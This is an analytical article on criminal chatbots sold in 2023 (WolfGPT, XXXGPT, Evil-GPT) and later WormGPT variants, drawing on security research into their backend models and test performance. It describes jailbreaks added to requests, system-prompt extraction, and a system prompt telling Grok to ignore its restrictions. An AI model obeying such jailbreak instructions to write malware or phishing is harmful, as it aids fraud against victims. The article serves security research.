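# WolfGPT, XXXGPT and Evil-GPT: chatbots sold to criminals after WormGPT in 2023

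## The adverts of July and August 2023

WolfGPT, XXXGPT and Evil-GPT were chatbots that anonymous sellers advertised to criminals on hacking forums and the messaging service Telegram in the summer of 2023. The sellers promised something like ChatGPT without the restrictions, which would write malicious software (malware) on request. All three followed WormGPT, a similar product that went on sale in June and became famous in July. In *Malla* (2024), the first systematic study of this trade, Lin, Liao and colleagues at Indiana University searched nine underground marketplaces and forums and found that listings for criminal chatbots rose from two to twelve during July and August.

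### How such a product can work

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to write text or computer code in response to a request, called a prompt. ChatGPT is an LLM that people use through a chat window. Its maker, OpenAI, trains its models to refuse harmful requests and offers a filter that checks what they write. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. People share jailbreaks openly on social media and dedicated websites. OpenAI disables those it finds, and users write new ones.

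Most people use ChatGPT through its website. A programmer can instead pay for the API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to OpenAI's model and receive the answers. OpenAI identifies the account to bill by a secret string of characters, the API key. With a key and a little programming, anyone can build a wrapper, a product that passes the user's request to someone else's model and shows the answer under its own brand. The wrapper can also add a jailbreak to every request without the customer seeing it.

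Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen data to change what it does, takes more work. Someone who wants to avoid OpenAI entirely can download and fine-tune an open model, one that its developer has published for others to run. Lin and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can give the best results on a particular task but needs suitable data and computing power, whereas prompting an unchanged model takes few resources but depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Most of the criminal chatbots they studied were built by prompting. A buyer could not tell from a screenshot of a chat window which method the seller had used.

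### WormGPT, the product they imitated

WormGPT's seller, who used the name "Last", announced it in March 2023 on Hack Forums, an English-language forum. *Hype vs. Reality*, a report by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro, traces the March post and the release in June. Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* dates the launch to 28 June and a second advert, on the Russian-language forum Exploit, to 14 July. Access cost €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost €5,000. Last told forum users that WormGPT was a custom system and did not depend on jailbreaking ChatGPT. He said it ran on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which the research group EleutherAI released in 2021.

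WormGPT became famous through a single blog post. In Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), a syndicated article from the security company SlashNext, the former hacker Daniel Kelley described asking WormGPT for an email that would pressure an account manager into paying a false invoice. He called the results "unsettling". According to the article's title, criminals were already using the tool for this kind of fraud, but the body described only SlashNext's own tests. SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom ‘WormGPT’ for business email compromise attacks* (2023) followed on the same day, 13 July, and more than a hundred outlets eventually covered the product, according to SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026).

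On 8 August, Brian Krebs's site Krebs on Security (2023) published an interview with WormGPT's creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who said he had roughly 200 paying customers and was now blocking subjects such as ransomware. The project closed almost at once, on 8 August according to Sancho and Ciancaglini and SOCRadar, or 9 August according to Outpost24. Last blamed the publicity, and conceded in his farewell message that WormGPT was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" which anyone could match with a well-known jailbreak. Sancho and Ciancaglini still thought it was most likely the only real custom LLM offered on Hack Forums.

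### The three adverts

Sancho and Ciancaglini found the three later products in separate places and judged them unrelated to one another. *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a study of four criminal forums by another security company, Sophos, also describes the posts first-hand.

| Product | Earliest advert traced | Place | Price | Proof offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WolfGPT | 28 July 2023 | Telegram channel "KEP TEAM" | $150, according to Lin and colleagues only | One screenshot; a code sample in at least one advert |
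| XXXGPT | 29 July 2023 | XSS | $90 a month | Posters; a public demo |
| Evil-GPT | 9 August 2023 | BreachForums | $10 | One screenshot |

The WolfGPT post was in Arabic and soon circulated on other underground channels. In Trend Micro's translation, the seller called the product "an ominous AI creation in Python" that outclassed both WormGPT and ChatGPT. The seller claimed that it produced encrypted malware and deceptive phishing texts (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), offered "absolute confidentiality" and improved daily. The post included a screenshot of the user interface. *WolfGPT* (2025), an article by the email-security company Barracuda, mentions at least one advert that included sample C++ code as a demonstration.

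A buyer could learn very little from the description's mention of Python, a widely used language in which a seller could write the simplest wrapper as easily as anything more ambitious. The seller also claimed confidentiality but did not explain how the product would achieve it.

WolfGPT then appeared on two forums. On BreachForums, an English-language forum that specialises in stolen data, a seller presented it as the alternative to WormGPT and FraudGPT (another criminal chatbot of that July). On XSS, an established Russian-language forum, Sophos saw a user share it as a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub, with no documentation. Its price is the least certain figure in the table. Neither Sancho and Ciancaglini nor Sophos give one, and Barracuda, which found little public information about it, guessed that WolfGPT was free or cheap. The $150 may come from the BreachForums thread,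 which Lin and colleagues cite alongside the Telegram post. If so, one person may have been charging for what another was giving away, but the adverts do not confirm this.

XXXGPT's seller advertised directly on XSS under the username "XXXGPT", offering "personalized bot AI customization" without censorship, backed by five experts. The thread's title began "do it all!" and listed botnets (networks of hijacked computers), remote-access tools and malware for cash machines. This was the most elaborate of the three campaigns. Sophos found several posters, one of which misspelled Google's chatbot Bard as "BART". Lin and colleagues found a storefront that took cryptocurrency and a demonstration copy on Poe, a public site where anyone can set up a chatbot. No source reports any evidence that the five experts existed. Sancho and Ciancaglini saw no replies or testimonials under the advert, but Sophos,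 whose article came out a little later, found forum users questioning it.

Evil-GPT appeared on BreachForums on 9 August, within a day of WormGPT's closure. The monitoring company FalconFeeds noticed that the seller, "AMLO", had joined the forum only that month. *Evil-GPT is the latest malicious AI chatbot to hit the darknet* (Hollingworth, 2023) quotes the post, in which AMLO offered "an amazing alternative to WormGPT", written entirely in Python, and called $10 "an unbeatable price". As proof, AMLO provided a screenshot in which a user asks for a program to steal browser cookies, the small files that can keep a person logged in to a website. The slogan above the request, "the ultimate enemy of ChatGPT", echoed the June advert reproduced by SOCRadar, in which Last had billed WormGPT as ChatGPT's "biggest enemy".

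### From forum post to news story

Few journalists saw these threads themselves. The trade press worked from screenshots of the adverts that FalconFeeds posted on Twitter. FalconFeeds shared the WolfGPT advert on 28 July and, according to Infosecurity Europe's *The Dark Side of Generative AI*, spotted XXXGPT on 31 July. Trend Micro says the XXXGPT advert was posted on 29 July.

Some news coverage repeated the sellers' claims as fact. Cyber Security News at first attributed them to the developers, but then listed nine kinds of malicious code that XXXGPT "provides" under "Features of XXXGPT", and credited WolfGPT with "complete confidentiality" without attribution. It reported no test of either product. Infosecurity Europe was more careful, using "allegedly" in places and admitting that little was known about WolfGPT. Yet both articles contain the same odd phrase about five experts "mainly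 tailored to your project", so at least one of them was repeating text from elsewhere. They should be treated as a single source, the seller. Hollingworth, by contrast, kept AMLO's words in quotation marks and described the screenshot as a screenshot.

Articles published two years later still relied on the adverts. Barracuda introduced WolfGPT as a "formidable player" that had "quickly gained traction among cybercriminals", but later in the article acknowledged "scant public evidence" of its use in any attack. The seller also used the word "formidable", in the translated Telegram post. Barracuda's companion article on Evil-GPT, which Smarter MSP republished, described "one documented case" in which the chatbot had produced a program to steal cookies and system data. AMLO's screenshot shows the same request, and the article identifies no other occasion. In a later revision, *Evil-GPT* (2025),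 Barracuda conceded that its specifics came "from the advertisement rather than independent testing", but kept the sentence about documented cases.

### What Trustwave examined

Writers on criminal chatbots also often cite the security company Trustwave, but its report *WormGPT and FraudGPT* covers only the two products in its title and does not mention WolfGPT, XXXGPT or Evil-GPT. The report is now on the website of the security company LevelBlue, and ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* dates it to August 2023.

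Trustwave's researcher had the adverts for WormGPT and FraudGPT, with their sample outputs, but no access to WormGPT itself. The report acknowledges that nothing ruled out a fake. The researcher put the sample requests to ordinary ChatGPT, which refused a direct request for the phishing email but, after some rewording, wrote a usable one that was more polite than WormGPT's. ChatGPT also gave a working answer to a malware request written in the style of a legitimate security tester, though its text messages fell well short of the malicious ones in FraudGPT's demo video. Trustwave concluded that, on these samples, WormGPT differed little from a well-prompted ChatGPT. The comparison is weak evidence about WormGPT because a seller chooses which samples to show, but it suggests that a convincing sample did not show that the seller had a special model.

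LevelBlue's *ChatGPT Update*, a summary of a Trustwave webinar, explains why the company did not buy access to the products: "we will not enrich a bad guy by buying the service". The company therefore said it was not certain how well they worked, and passed on reports from people on the dark web who had subscribed and were satisfied. The summary's prices also differ from those in the original WormGPT thread. It lists €60 a month or €500 a year for both products, while the report lists €60 to €100 a month for WormGPT.

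Sources disagree more widely about WormGPT's age. Trustwave says it was "born in March 2021", two years before the announcement that Sancho and Ciancaglini found. SC Media's *Crimeware tool WormGPT* and SiliconANGLE also put the start of development in 2021. A 2023 start is much better supported. In the Exploit advert that Outpost24 examined, the seller claimed to have been working on it since February 2023, and nobody could have pitched it as an alternative to ChatGPT before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The error probably comes from SlashNext's post, where Kelley wrote that WormGPT was based on "the GPTJ language model, which was developed in 2021". A hasty reader could take that as the date of WormGPT itself. Last also opened his Hack Forums account in January 2021, which may have added to the confusion.

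### What an advert can prove

The adverts show that somebody offered these products on a known day and usually at a known price. They are also decent evidence of what the sellers thought would sell. The sellers of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT both compared their products to WormGPT by name, which made sense only if buyers had heard of it. AMLO asked for a single payment of a tenth of WormGPT's monthly price. Sellers repeatedly offered confidentiality and freedom from censorship. Sancho and Ciancaglini saw the same concerns across that summer's criminal chatbots, whose customers wanted malicious code without being refused and without leaving their name on an OpenAI account.

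The adverts provide almost no evidence of whether a product worked or which model wrote its answers. The WolfGPT and Evil-GPT screenshots could have come from a fine-tuned model, a wrapper around ChatGPT or a mock-up with no model behind it. XXXGPT, however, had a demo on Poe that strangers could try without paying.

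## What inspection found behind the brand names

Someone had to obtain a product and look inside it to learn which model wrote its answers. Lin and colleagues did this for WolfGPT, XXXGPT and Evil-GPT. They used 145 search terms related to language models to gather 13,353 listings from the nine marketplaces and forums they studied, covering 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. They then used GPT-4 to pick out likely candidates and checked the text and images by hand. Only 25 listings were for criminal chatbots, and these advertised 14 different products.

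The researchers obtained nine of the 14. They first asked each seller for a voucher copy, a free sample meant to show that the product is real, and paid only if they did not get one. They got two free and bought the other seven. Their university's ethics board approved the purchases, and the agreed rules forbade them to unmask the sellers. The seller of a product called DarkBERT became suspicious when they asked what it could do and refused to deal with them. They also made three other payments and received nothing.

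### The three backend models

Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, the readable text of a program, so the researchers could look up which model each one called. Evil-GPT called a model they name Davinci-003, and WolfGPT called Davinci-002, both from OpenAI. For XXXGPT, the researchers had the demo on Poe, where the hosting page states which model a chatbot runs on. XXXGPT ran on GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT at its launch.

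| Product | What the researchers inspected | Backend model | Added to the user's request | Status in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil-GPT | Source code | Davinci-003 | Nothing | Not working |
| WolfGPT | Source code | Davinci-002 | Nothing | Not working |
| XXXGPT | Demo on Poe | GPT-3.5 | A jailbreak | Accessible |

This is much better evidence than the adverts. The researchers had to infer the backend models of three other products in the study, DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT, from the style of their answers, using a classifier trained on 15,114 responses from six candidate models. They did not rely on that method for their findings on Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and XXXGPT.

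Some doubt remains about which copies Lin and colleagues inspected. Sancho and Ciancaglini found a GitHub repository under the WolfGPT name containing a small Python wrapper around "the ChatGPT API", and called it "possibly unrelated" to the Telegram advert. Lin and colleagues do not say whether their copy came from that repository. If several programs were circulating as WolfGPT, the Davinci-002 result holds for one of them. The XXXGPT seller could in principle have run the $90 version on a different model from the demo, though a seller with a better model would have had good reason to show it.

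Lin and colleagues also compared the products' code with code anyone could get for free. They combined 96 public jailbreaks that still worked on GPT-3.5 with malicious requests from the adverts, then scored the overlap between the resulting code and each product's code from 0 to 1. XXXGPT's closest match scored 0.84. According to the paper's text, one XXXGPT program was identical to a jailbreak-generated one except for the comments, although the caption attributes the printed example to MakerGPT. XXXGPT's average score was only 0.25, and the highest of several thousand scores is bound to look impressive. Code from the same model would also tend to be similar whichever jailbreak the seller used. The comparison is better evidence that buyers didn't need XXXGPT than of where its jailbreak came from.

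### Which Davinci, and was it "uncensored"?

The study shortens model names in a way that can mislead. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Lin and colleagues give the same date for their Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. But OpenAI also had a separate model called davinci-002, which remained available for years after that and was scheduled for retirement in September 2026.

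That second model, davinci-002, is a base model, trained to continue a text but not to do what a user asks. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes such models as "not trained with instruction following". It was also barely available in time for WolfGPT, which was on offer by 28 July 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, published on 6 July, promised early access "in the coming weeks". WolfGPT therefore almost certainly used text-davinci-002.

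Lin and colleagues class both models as uncensored, which they define as able to produce any content, however harmful, without filtering. Their other two examples are Pygmalion-13B, whose developers fine-tuned one of Meta's models on sexual and other "not safe for work" material, and a model with the word "Uncensored" in its name. By contrast, OpenAI lists the Davinci models under InstructGPT, a family it trained with human feedback. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts, and OpenAI used both to fine-tune GPT-3. Text-davinci-002 was fine-tuned only on human-written examples and top-rated outputs, according to a description from OpenAI relayed in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on LessWrong. Text-davinci-003 also learned from the rankings.

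OpenAI had tried to make these models safer, but above all it had made them better at following instructions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) warns that such models "may become more susceptible to misuse if instructed to produce unsafe outputs" and describes reliable refusal as an open research problem. "Uncensored" is a fair description of how the two models behaved, since Evil-GPT and WolfGPT needed no jailbreak. But "weakly guarded" would be more accurate, because nobody had stripped out their safeguards, and OpenAI's usage rules and monitoring applied to them as to its other models.

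### What happened to a buyer's request

Suppose that a buyer asked Evil-GPT for a phishing email.

1. The buyer typed the request into the program, under Evil-GPT's name and slogan.
2. The program attached an API key and sent the request to OpenAI over the internet. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT sent the buyer's words unchanged. A product like XXXGPT would have put a jailbreak with them.
3. OpenAI checked the key, ran its model on the text and charged the account to which the key belonged.
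4. The program received the answer and displayed it as Evil-GPT's.

The seller contributed only the program. All of the writing happened in step 3.

The account holder paid OpenAI's bill. Both text-davinci models cost $20 per million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), so a request and answer totaling about 750 words cost roughly two cents. Evil-GPT's buyers probably paid this on top of the $10 price. Sancho and Ciancaglini cite a BreachForums user who claimed to have tested the product and said it needed an OpenAI key. The price also suggests that buyers paid the bill, because a seller who covered it would have lost money on any customer who used more than half a million tokens.

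A seller could also use a stolen API key. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* warns customers that anyone who finds an exposed key can make requests at the owner's expense, and notes that sharing keys breaks the company's terms. Visitors to XXXGPT's demo needed no key because Poe supplies the connection to the model.

OpenAI received the full text of each request and generated the full answer, no matter who paid. McKay described the 2023 policy in *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users*. OpenAI could run API text through automatic safety checks, kept it for up to 30 days unless the law required longer, and let authorised staff and outside contractors see it. It could also suspend accounts that broke the rules. Under its current policy, which is similar, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default.

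WolfGPT's seller promised "absolute confidentiality", which a wrapper of this kind cannot provide. If buyers used their own keys, each request reached OpenAI with the buyer's account attached. If the seller supplied the key, OpenAI saw the seller's account instead, which gave the buyer some anonymity. But OpenAI still received the text, and the seller could read it too if the requests passed through the seller's server. Lin and colleagues do not report whose key WolfGPT used.

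Sancho and Ciancaglini repeat a forum user's argument that Evil-GPT might be a bargain at $10 if it came with a key unconnected to the buyer, up-to-date jailbreaks and a working VPN (a service that hides a user's internet address). Evil-GPT appears to have lacked the first two. The tester's report suggests that buyers had to find their own key, and Lin and colleagues found no jailbreak in the code.

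### What other investigators concluded

Sancho and Ciancaglini inferred from the same tester's report that Evil-GPT was a wrapper around ChatGPT. It was a wrapper, but its source code later showed that it used an older model than ChatGPT's. They had less evidence about WolfGPT and XXXGPT, and listed all three products under "possibly fake LLMs".

They made a more general argument about four other products, FraudGPT, DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT, which a single Telegram channel advertised together in July 2023. They reasoned that even a dedicated team would need months to develop one custom model, and these sellers would have had to pay for four, including the computing power to train and run them. They also found no proof that any of the four worked, and thought the products most likely passed requests to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts. The argument is weaker for WolfGPT,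 XXXGPT and Evil-GPT, because each had its own seller and nobody needed to build several models at once, but the inspection makes it unnecessary for these three.

*Exploring the World of AI Jailbreaks*, a SlashNext post syndicated by Security Boulevard, reported that EscapeGPT's developer had confirmed in conversation with the company that the product was an interface to a jailbroken public model. Lin and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion from EscapeGPT's network traffic, which named GPT-3.5 and contained a setting for a jailbreak. SlashNext concluded that most such tools, except WormGPT, were wrappers whose only real advantage was anonymity. That conclusion does not necessarily apply to WolfGPT, XXXGPT or Evil-GPT, because SlashNext's list included only EscapeGPT, BadGPT, DarkGPT and Black Hat GPT.

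### Three meanings of "scam"

People who call criminal chatbots scams may mean that the seller took the money and delivered nothing, passed off a wrapper around an existing model as a new one, or sold a real but bad product. One of these can be true without the others.

Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT in cryptocurrency but never received access, which all three websites had promised to email automatically once the payment went through. Other buyers complained on forums that they had also paid for WormGPT and received nothing. Some of these victims may have paid an impostor. One WormGPT storefront that the researchers cite advertised a "v4", and a storefront was still open in June 2024, ten months after Last closed the project.

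Nobody has shown that the sellers of these three products failed to deliver them. The researchers had working copies of Evil-GPT and WolfGPT. They also had a working demo of XXXGPT, but the demo does not show what a customer received for $90.

The charge of selling a wrapper as a new model fits WolfGPT best. Its seller called it an "AI creation" that outclassed ChatGPT, but the program only forwarded requests to one of OpenAI's older models. Evil-GPT's advert was similarly misleading. It called the program "the ultimate enemy of ChatGPT", though the program relied on OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, for every answer. Its seller, AMLO, did avoid an outright lie about the technology, at least in the passages reporters quoted, since the program may well have been written in Python. The charge is weakest against XXXGPT, because its seller offered "customization" and put the demo on a site that displayed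 the underlying model's name, so a careful buyer could have found out.

XXXGPT did poorly in Lin and colleagues' tests, while Evil-GPT and WolfGPT were among the better products for some tasks.

### When OpenAI retired the models

A wrapper stops working when its supplier withdraws the model. On 6 July 2023, three weeks before the WolfGPT advert and almost five weeks before the one for Evil-GPT, OpenAI announced that it would shut down both text-davinci models. Both sellers were therefore advertising products whose end date was already public, but none of the published excerpts from their adverts mentions it. OpenAI wanted to free computing capacity and move programmers to its newer chat interface, and its decision had nothing to do with crime.

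About a week before the shutdown, OpenAI emailed developers who had used the old models in the previous 14 days. The forum post *PSA* includes a copy of the message. Evil-GPT buyers who used a personal key may therefore have been warned by OpenAI that the tool was about to stop working. The models went offline on 4 January 2024, and Lin and colleagues found that this stopped Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and DarkGPT from working. Evil-GPT had lasted just under five months from its advert, and WolfGPT slightly more than five.

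The repair would have been small, because OpenAI recommended a "drop-in replacement", gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which a programmer could select by changing the model's name in the code. A buyer with the source code could have tried this, though the newer model might have refused more requests. Lin and colleagues do not mention any updated version. XXXGPT's demo, which ran on a model that OpenAI continued to offer, stayed on Poe from July 2023 until at least March 2024 despite breaking the site's rules.

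In August 2025, some 20 months after the shutdown, Barracuda was still describing WolfGPT's abilities in the present tense. It said the product could hide malicious code from security software, and relayed a claim that it drew on "extensive datasets of existing malware". Barracuda did say that WolfGPT might be just a repackaged interface, but Lin and colleagues had reported a year earlier that the program sent requests to an ordinary OpenAI model and added nothing.

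### The same construction in 2025

Later sellers kept the method and borrowed WormGPT's name. Simonovich (2025) examined two of their products in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, a report for the security company Cato Networks. A seller called "xzin0vich" had announced one on BreachForums in October 2024, and "keanu" had advertised the other there in February 2025. Customers used both through Telegram. Simonovich got access and confirmed that each would write a phishing email and a program to steal Windows passwords. Simonovich then used jailbreaks to make the chatbots reveal how they worked.

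Keanu's version answered that it ran on Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Simonovich extracted its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. It included an instruction for Grok to ignore its restrictions. A few days later, keanu had changed the prompt, adding instructions against revealing it. Simonovich concluded that the product was a wrapper on Grok's API with a jailbreak in the system prompt, which is essentially how XXXGPT worked.

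The system prompt of xzin0vich's version mentioned Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, and the chatbot gave technical details that match Mixtral's design. Simonovich considered whether the mention might be a leftover or a decoy, but judged with "high confidence" that Mixtral was the backend model. He thought the seller had probably fine-tuned it on criminal material, though he reported no direct evidence of that.

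This is weaker evidence than source code, because a model can be wrong about its own identity and a seller can instruct it to give a false name. The leaked instructions are stronger evidence than the chatbots' answers, because keanu had a reason to hide them and tried to. CyberScoop, reporting the findings, described products sold as WormGPTs as "usually cobbled together from open-source models and other toolsets".

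xAI can read what buyers send and receive through Grok's API and can cut off the account, just as OpenAI could with Evil-GPT. A seller can download Mixtral and run it privately, without any AI company seeing the requests or being able to shut the product down. Simonovich did not establish whether xzin0vich did this or rented access from a hosting company.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied another successor, WormGPT 4, whose sellers began advertising around 27 September 2025. They charged $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access, and buyers could also get the source code. In Unit 42's tests, the product wrote a ransom note and a working script to encrypt a victim's PDF files. Unit 42 did not identify the backend model, and the developers would not say whether they had trained a model or were jailbreaking someone else's. The findings therefore do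 not establish that WormGPT 4 is a "purpose-built" model, as Unit 42 describes it.

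## How well the products worked when tested

In September and October 2023, while OpenAI still offered the models behind Evil-GPT and WolfGPT, Lin and colleagues tested the nine products they had obtained. They asked the products for malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites, and scored the answers automatically.

### The requests and the scoring

The researchers copied 45 requests from screenshots in the sellers' listings that showed the products in use: 35 for code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites. They dropped the 14 code requests that did not specify Python, C or C++, because they could not check other languages reliably in bulk. They gave each of the remaining 31 requests to every product three times, so each product was asked for code 63 times, for a phishing email 15 times and for a phishing website 15 times.

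Using requests from the sellers' adverts probably made the products look better than they were, since sellers choose examples that got good-looking answers. But each product was also tested on requests from its rivals' adverts.

The scoring had three stages, and an answer had to pass each one to reach the next.

1. Format: the answer had to contain code, an email or a web page. A program looked for signs such as a greeting or a marked block of code.
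2. Basic quality: code had to compile, meaning that the standard software for its language accepted it as a grammatical program. A website had to open in a browser. An email had to score 12 or less on the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. The index adds the average number of words in a sentence to the percentage of long words, and multiplies the total by 0.4.
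3. Evasion: VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus scanners, had to miss the code or website. For emails, the test was a commercial spam filter called OOPSpam.

Each score is a share of all answers, so a refusal counts as a failure at every stage. A product could score low because it refused or because it wrote something broken.

Lin and colleagues published the answers and the scoring scripts, so anyone can recompute the results, though they will differ slightly where the outside detection tools have changed. Nobody can send new requests to the original versions of Evil-GPT or WolfGPT, because OpenAI has retired both of the models they used.

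### Code that compiled

| Measure | Evil-GPT | WolfGPT | XXXGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code answers that compiled | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Compilable programs out of 63 (derived) | about 36 | about 33 | about 3 |
| Exploits that worked on a training system | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Average similarity to code from public jailbreaks | 0.20 | 0.28 (advert samples only) | 0.25 |
| Highest similarity to code from public jailbreaks | 0.57 | 0.37 (advert samples only) | 0.84 |

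The counts in the second row are the rates multiplied by 63. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT differ by about three programs, which is too few to rank one above the other, especially as the 63 answers cover only 21 different requests. XXXGPT was plainly worse than both. Two other products, DarkGPT and EscapeGPT, were the best of the nine at writing code.

The researchers ran the same tests on two open models that other criminal chatbots had used. Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored always answered in the form of code, but only 17% of its answers compiled, compared with 47% for Pygmalion-13B. According to Lin and colleagues, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT slightly outperformed both models on all three code measures, although they could at most have matched Luna's perfect score for format.

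Every compilable program from the two open models also got past VirusTotal. But antivirus scanners rely heavily on recognising files that resemble known malware, and these programs were newly written. A harmless program would also pass, and the scoring did not measure whether a program did what the request asked.

### Code that had to work

The researchers therefore set a harder task. They asked all nine products for exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) targeting five publicly catalogued flaws in contact-centre software and Siemens products. Of the 125 answers, 72% contained code and just under half compiled.

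The researchers could not obtain the affected software or devices, so they tried the compilable exploits for three of the five flaws on WebGoat, a deliberately insecure application for teaching security. They did not test those for the other two. Seven programs succeeded, four by attacking a database and three by overrunning a program's memory. This was a generous test, because the researchers ran each program's attack code without the part that connects to a target. In one of XXXGPT's successful answers, the user still had to write the code for communicating with the vulnerable device.

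Six of the seven came from XXXGPT and the other from BadGPT, which also ran on GPT-3.5. This was surprising because XXXGPT had produced only about three compilable programs in the main test. GPT-3.5 may have been less likely to refuse requests to demonstrate catalogued flaws because security professionals make them too. If so, XXXGPT's low score in the main test was due more to refusals than to poor programming.

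All of these results come from models of 2022 and 2023. They cannot represent newer products, because two years later Unit 42 got a working encryption script from WormGPT 4. Barracuda reported in 2025 that specially built criminal models had declined and that attackers had switched to bypassing the safeguards of mainstream models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. Evil-GPT was never a specially built model. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, a hands-on test of a later criminal chatbot, Trend Micro still advised readers to "watch, not fear" such tools.

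### Phishing emails

WolfGPT did best with emails because its emails got through the spam filter more often than any other product's. The filter caught every email from Pygmalion-13B and let through only two of Luna's 15 (13%). Readability differed little, since Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and the two open models all produced readable emails more than 85% of the time.

WolfGPT's emails were short, averaging 67 words, and the filter found about three suspicious terms in each. It found seven in Pygmalion's and nearly 11 in those from free chatbots that users had set up on Poe and a similar site, FlowGPT. A short email has fewer words for a filter to flag, so WolfGPT's success probably came more from brevity than from skill at deception. The emails also contained no sender's address or web link, both of which a filter would normally examine. Each product was tested with only 15 emails, so one email changes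 the score by almost seven percentage points.

Some coverage claimed more than the scores showed. Iyer (2024), in *Studying Underground Market for Large Language Models*, credited WolfGPT with "remarkable skill in creating convincing phishing scams", but the scores came from a readability formula and a spam filter, which cannot measure whether an email would convince a person.

The researchers showed 83 participants phishing material from the criminal chatbots alongside other phishing material, and asked whether each item was phishing, to which they could answer "yes", "sort of" or "no". Participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails and 69% of the ordinary ones already in circulation, so the chatbots' emails were somewhat less deceptive.

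About 77% of the chatbots' phishing emails urgently demanded something, such as a password reset, an account check or a money transfer, compared with 30% of ordinary phishing emails. Most of the ordinary emails instead invited the reader to get in touch or open an attachment, in preparation for a later attack. The chatbots' websites aroused more suspicion than other phishing sites, and had fewer colours and simpler logos.

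The requests may explain some of this difference. The chatbots wrote the kind of email that the sellers' demonstrations called for, and a more experienced criminal might have asked for something subtler. The participants also saw no sender addresses or links, which people often use to spot a fake. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the emails appear more effective than they would be in an inbox. The percentages cover the criminal chatbots as a group, so they can't be used to judge WolfGPT's short emails separately.

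### Price and quality

A higher price did not mean a better product. Evil-GPT, which cost a one-time $10, wrote more than ten times as many compilable programs as XXXGPT, which cost $90 a month. WolfGPT, which reportedly cost $150, was no better at code than Evil-GPT, though its emails got past the filter more often. DarkGPT, one of the two best at code, cost 78 cents for 50 messages.

The products were wrappers, so OpenAI's models wrote the answers and what a seller charged had no effect on them. A seller could affect quality by choosing a different model or adding a better jailbreak, but neither had to cost much. XXXGPT's seller chose a model that was more likely to refuse requests than Evil-GPT's, and then needed a jailbreak to overcome the refusals.

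### Could a buyer have got the same thing free?

Researchers compared XXXGPT's code with code from free public jailbreaks using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct elements that two programs share by the number that appear in either. For example, if two programs have 50 distinct elements each and share 20, they have 80 in all and score 20/80, or 0.25. XXXGPT's closest match scored 0.84, but its average was only 0.25.

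The public jailbreaks produced 3,908 answers containing code, while all nine products together produced 146. The smaller number of answers from the products may partly explain why XXXGPT's highest score against the other criminal chatbots was only 0.51.

The averages allow a fairer comparison. XXXGPT's code had an average similarity of 0.25 to the public jailbreaks' code and 0.18 to the other products' code. Evil-GPT's averages were 0.20 and 0.17. Lin and colleagues conclude that the products' code was consistently closer to the jailbreak code than to one another's, but the differences are small, and the samples from WormGPT's adverts were slightly closer to the other products' code.

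It is also impossible to tell from the averages whether a product used a jailbreak. Evil-GPT and CodeGPT had almost the same average, though only CodeGPT used one. Still, a buyer with a free jailbreak could have got at least one program very similar to XXXGPT's.

### What buyers said

Forum users' experience of XXXGPT fits the measurements well. Sophos found one user who could not get the demo to write malware because it still gave censored answers. Another asked whether the seller was offering more than a jailbreak prompt. The free chatbots on Poe are further evidence that a jailbreak often failed to overcome a model's training. Most of the free chatbots in the study ran on GPT-3.5, and those on Poe refused, on ethical grounds, 55% of the requests for phishing websites.

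A Hack Forums moderator gave Evil-GPT mild praise, writing that it was "not accurate for blackhat [criminal hacking] questions nor coding complex malware" but might be worth buying to play around with. This roughly matches the test results, in which a little over half of its answers to simple requests compiled and none of its exploits succeeded on the training system.

Lin and colleagues also saw that the listings for Evil-GPT and WolfGPT kept getting positive reviews. Reviews in a seller's own thread are weak evidence, since the seller or a friend can write them. Only ten of the 25 listings had any feedback. Sophos thought WolfGPT had attracted little attention, good or bad.

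Abnormal Security's *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* (2024) reports that users suspected the products that followed WormGPT, including EscapeGPT, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT, were jailbroken versions of ChatGPT. When asked for help with crimes, some of the products gave replies such as "I'm unable to perform illegal activities". In the tests, however, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT wrote compilable code for more than half of the code requests and readable phishing emails for nearly all of the email requests, so they cannot have refused most of the time.

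Abnormal Security does not specify which of the three products gave the refusals. EscapeGPT is the most likely, because it ran on GPT-3.5, a model trained to refuse. Some users may also have had a different program with the same name, or a copy connected to a newer model after OpenAI retired the old ones. The recorded answers from Evil-GPT and WolfGPT are better evidence than a general description of forum complaints, at least for the copies the researchers tested.

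### Looking for traces in real attacks

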